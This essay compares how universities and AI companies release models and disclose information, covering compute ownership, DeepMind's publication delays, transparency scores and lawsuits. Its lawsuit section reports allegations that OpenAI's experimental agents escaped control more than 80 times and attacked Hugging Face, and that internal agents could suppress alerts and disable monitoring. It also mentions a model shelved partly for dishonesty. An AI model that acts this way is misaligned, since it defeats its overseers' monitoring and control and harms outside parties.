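### Who can afford to train one

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 95 notable AI models from 2025. Companies alone produced 87 of them, universities alone produced one, and the two jointly produced five. The list includes only models that set records, drew many citations or mattered historically, so it leaves out most of what universities make. The gap is smaller over the period from 2014 to 2025, when Google produced 191 such models and the leading universities, Stanford and Tsinghua, produced 26 each.

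Companies also own most of the hardware. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), their share of the computing power of AI supercomputers rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, calculated that the total computing power of the public machines grew 1.8-fold a year, while that of the companies' machines grew 2.7-fold. According to the same group, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

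University researchers can rent some of this hardware through cloud services if they can find the money, so figures on ownership exaggerate the gap in access. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centres hold the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 processors. Meta trained OPT-175B in 2022 on 992 older processors.

Robin, of OpenAI's policy team, had predicted this in a conversation with Shevlane. Robin said that if experiments came to cost billions of dollars, nobody would get that much compute "just as a favour from a cloud provider". The Brown students had trained their copy of GPT-2 on compute they got that way.

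### DeepMind's new rules for papers

Company managers can block papers as well as models, and at Google DeepMind they have reportedly begun to block papers more often. The *Financial Times* reported the change in April 2025, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that the laboratory was holding some papers back for six months and required several approvals before publication.

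The delay applied to work the company considered strategic. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a current researcher as telling the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now." Google researchers had published the Transformer, the network design behind BERT and the GPT models, when the company had much less reason to guard it. A former researcher said DeepMind now cared more about products than publishing results for the public good.

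Researchers also told the newspaper that DeepMind had held back work showing weaker results from Google's own models and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. A company has an obvious reason to suppress weak results from its own models. The reason for withholding work on a rival's flaws is less clear, because publishing it would help the company promote its own models, but DeepMind may have wanted to avoid a public quarrel.

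All these accounts come from one newspaper article based on seven unnamed sources, some of whom had left the company and may have had grievances. But seven is a fair number for a story about internal rules, and the rules they described are specific.

### Companies disclose less than they did

University researchers need other people to confirm their results, because few colleagues will build on a finding that nobody else can reproduce. A company's customers, however, may be satisfied if the product works. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much companies tell the public by grading 13 of them on 100 items of information about how they build their main models, how the models behave and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025, close to the 37 in the first edition in 2023.

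Some of that fall may come from changes in method. Wan and colleagues changed the list of items, graded some companies for the first time, and had to collect the information themselves for six companies. Comparing the six companies that appear in all three editions is more informative. Of these, Meta and OpenAI took the top two places in 2023 and the bottom two in 2025. Meta's score halved between 2024 and 2025. AI21 improved greatly overall, but it disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 and not in 2025.

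Companies were most secretive about training data, compute, and what happens after release, including who uses a model and for what. They said more about their tests, but often too little for anyone to repeat them. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data.

Business customers seem to get better answers. The three companies with the highest scores (IBM, with 95, then Writer and AI21) sell mainly to other businesses. Those customers probably ask more questions before buying than people who use a chatbot at home.

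Training code has also become rare. Stanford HAI counted 80 notable models from 2025 released without training code and only four with open-source training code. In 2020 the two groups were about equal. At NeurIPS, by contrast, most accepted papers already came with code in 2019. Most conference papers are not about notable models, so the comparison is loose, but it shows how little the conferences' expectations affect the most important models.

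Some information now goes to governments or selected partners instead of being published. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on private disclosure. A regulator may therefore learn things about a model that a university researcher cannot.

### Who ends up in court

A company can be sued over a model it keeps private. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns experimental models that OpenAI was testing without the safeguards it gives its public ones. Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper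 oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. He added that OpenAI had already published technical and independent reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards.

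OpenAI faces lawsuits over released products too. Florida sued the company and Sam Altman, alleging that they knowingly released ChatGPT and marketed it aggressively, including to children, while hiding serious risks. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* calls the case the first of its kind by a state. Boone reports that at least eight states had brought cases about the chatbot by the time California sued over the attack.

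California's suit also gives companies a reason to publish less about danger. Bonta uses OpenAI's own statements against it, noting that the company has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. He also cites its October report that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A cautious lawyer might conclude that a frank safety report would help the other side in court. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and telling his investigators too little, so withholding information carries legal risks too.

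Academics have faced milder blame than companies, mostly from conference reviewers and colleagues online. A student who posts a model for free has no customers to mislead and little money to pay damages.

### Does danger explain what companies hide?

If companies withhold models because they are dangerous, they should keep back whatever could help someone do harm and publish the rest. Several cases fit this well:

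- **Claude Mythos Preview:** Anthropic restricted a model that was exceptionally good at hacking, but published a long report on it and let defenders use it.
- **The protein-design study:** the team led by Microsoft published its paper in *Science* and restricted only the hazardous data and code.
- **GPT-6.1 Astra:** OpenAI gave up a planned launch because of how the model behaved, although dishonesty would also have put off customers.

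OpenAI would not disclose even the size of GPT-4. Safety does not explain that secrecy well unless slowing a race between laboratories counts as a safety measure. That defence is hard to refute, because almost any technical detail helps somebody build a model.

Companies' motives are clearer when they withhold information that would help neither an attacker nor someone building a model. DeepMind reportedly suppressed its own models' weaker results, and Wan and colleagues found that companies across the industry disclose little about how people use their models. Embarrassment and fear of lawsuits explain these omissions better than danger does. Indifference may also play a part, since companies that prepared their own transparency reports scored considerably higher for openness.

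Danger has not restrained every company with a similarly capable model, though it should. In October 2026 the best open-weight model at hacking was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, around when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The comparison may not have included Mythos Preview, so it does not prove that Z.ai gave away an equally dangerous model, but it does show that two companies can make opposite decisions about models with roughly similar abilities.

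### Does competition?

If companies keep secrets because of competition, they will also hide harmless facts that would help a rival, and leading companies will hide more than those trying to catch up.

The companies that post weights provide a good test, because a criminal needs a working model, while a competitor that can train its own would rather have the training code and data. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all let people download their main models, yet they averaged only 30 on the Transparency Index. They released the part that is easiest to misuse and withheld much of the information about how they made it. The notable models of 2025 show the same pattern. Unrestricted weights were the second most common form of release, after API access, but only four models had open-source training code.

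Chinese companies also have less income to protect. The six leading ones earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI. A free model can win them users who would otherwise have paid an American company. OpenAI put little of its income at risk by giving away gpt-oss, which was weaker than a model it was selling. NVIDIA published the code for Megatron because it sells the chips that run such code.

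DeepMind waited six months to publish papers it considered strategic. This is the clearest case of a company gaining commercially from a delay, because slowing competitors benefits Google more than slowing criminals does.

But competition alone does not explain why OpenAI gave away the largest GPT-2 in 2019. It also does not easily explain Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave Google and Microsoft early use of its best model although both sell competing AI products. Using a model reveals much less than having its weights, so Anthropic risked only part of its advantage. Still, a company that cared only about staying ahead would have had little reason to help its rivals repair their software.

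### Does cost?

If cost explains the split, universities would publish models like the companies' when someone else paid to train them, and they usually have. Google's free compute led to a public copy of GPT-2, and a French state supercomputer led to BLOOM. The Arc Institute, with help from NVIDIA, trained Evo 2 with more compute than OpenAI used for GPT-3 and still published it.

But Connor Leahy, the Facebook and Harvard team, and Maiwald and colleagues all chose not to post models they had, and the Arc Institute's team left viruses that infect humans out of Evo 2's training data. These cases suggest that a university with a model like Mythos 5.2 might not simply post it, but no university has had one, so this part of the prediction is untested.

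Cost is also a poor guide to what a company does with a model after training it. Meta spent millions of dollars on LLaMA and gave the next version to almost anyone who wanted it. Training costs mostly determine who owns the strongest models, and the owners then decide whether to release them for other reasons. Cost can still affect that decision, though, because a company that has spent a fortune on a model needs to earn it back. Robin expected open copies of GPT-3 to appear eventually and hoped to keep customers with a faster, more reliable service and newer versions. That plan only works for a company that can afford to keep training new models.

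Better methods could help groups with less money build capable models. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer weights, thanks to carefully selected training data. The Allen Institute for AI, the non-profit that helped to build Grover, made the model and posts its models' weights, code and training data. The comparison covers only some tests, and Grok 4 was no longer among the strongest models in 2026. But if a non-profit can get this close, lack of money is not the only thing that keeps universities from building strong models.

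### People who move between the two

Researchers have moved between these organizations more easily than the organizations have changed their publishing rules. Rowan Zellers published Grover and later joined OpenAI. Irene Solaiman worked on OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 and later on the open BLOOM project. Kevin Klyman helped lead the Transparency Index at Stanford and joined Google in October 2025, after the team had finalized the scores.

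More AI researchers may now be staying in universities. The number of new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and the additional graduates went into academia, not industry, according to a summary of Stanford's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026).

A survey by Zhang and colleagues found few differences of opinion between university and company researchers, which is consistent with researchers moving between the two. But nobody has tracked what researchers release before and after they change jobs, and those who mind secrecy least may be most likely to join a company.
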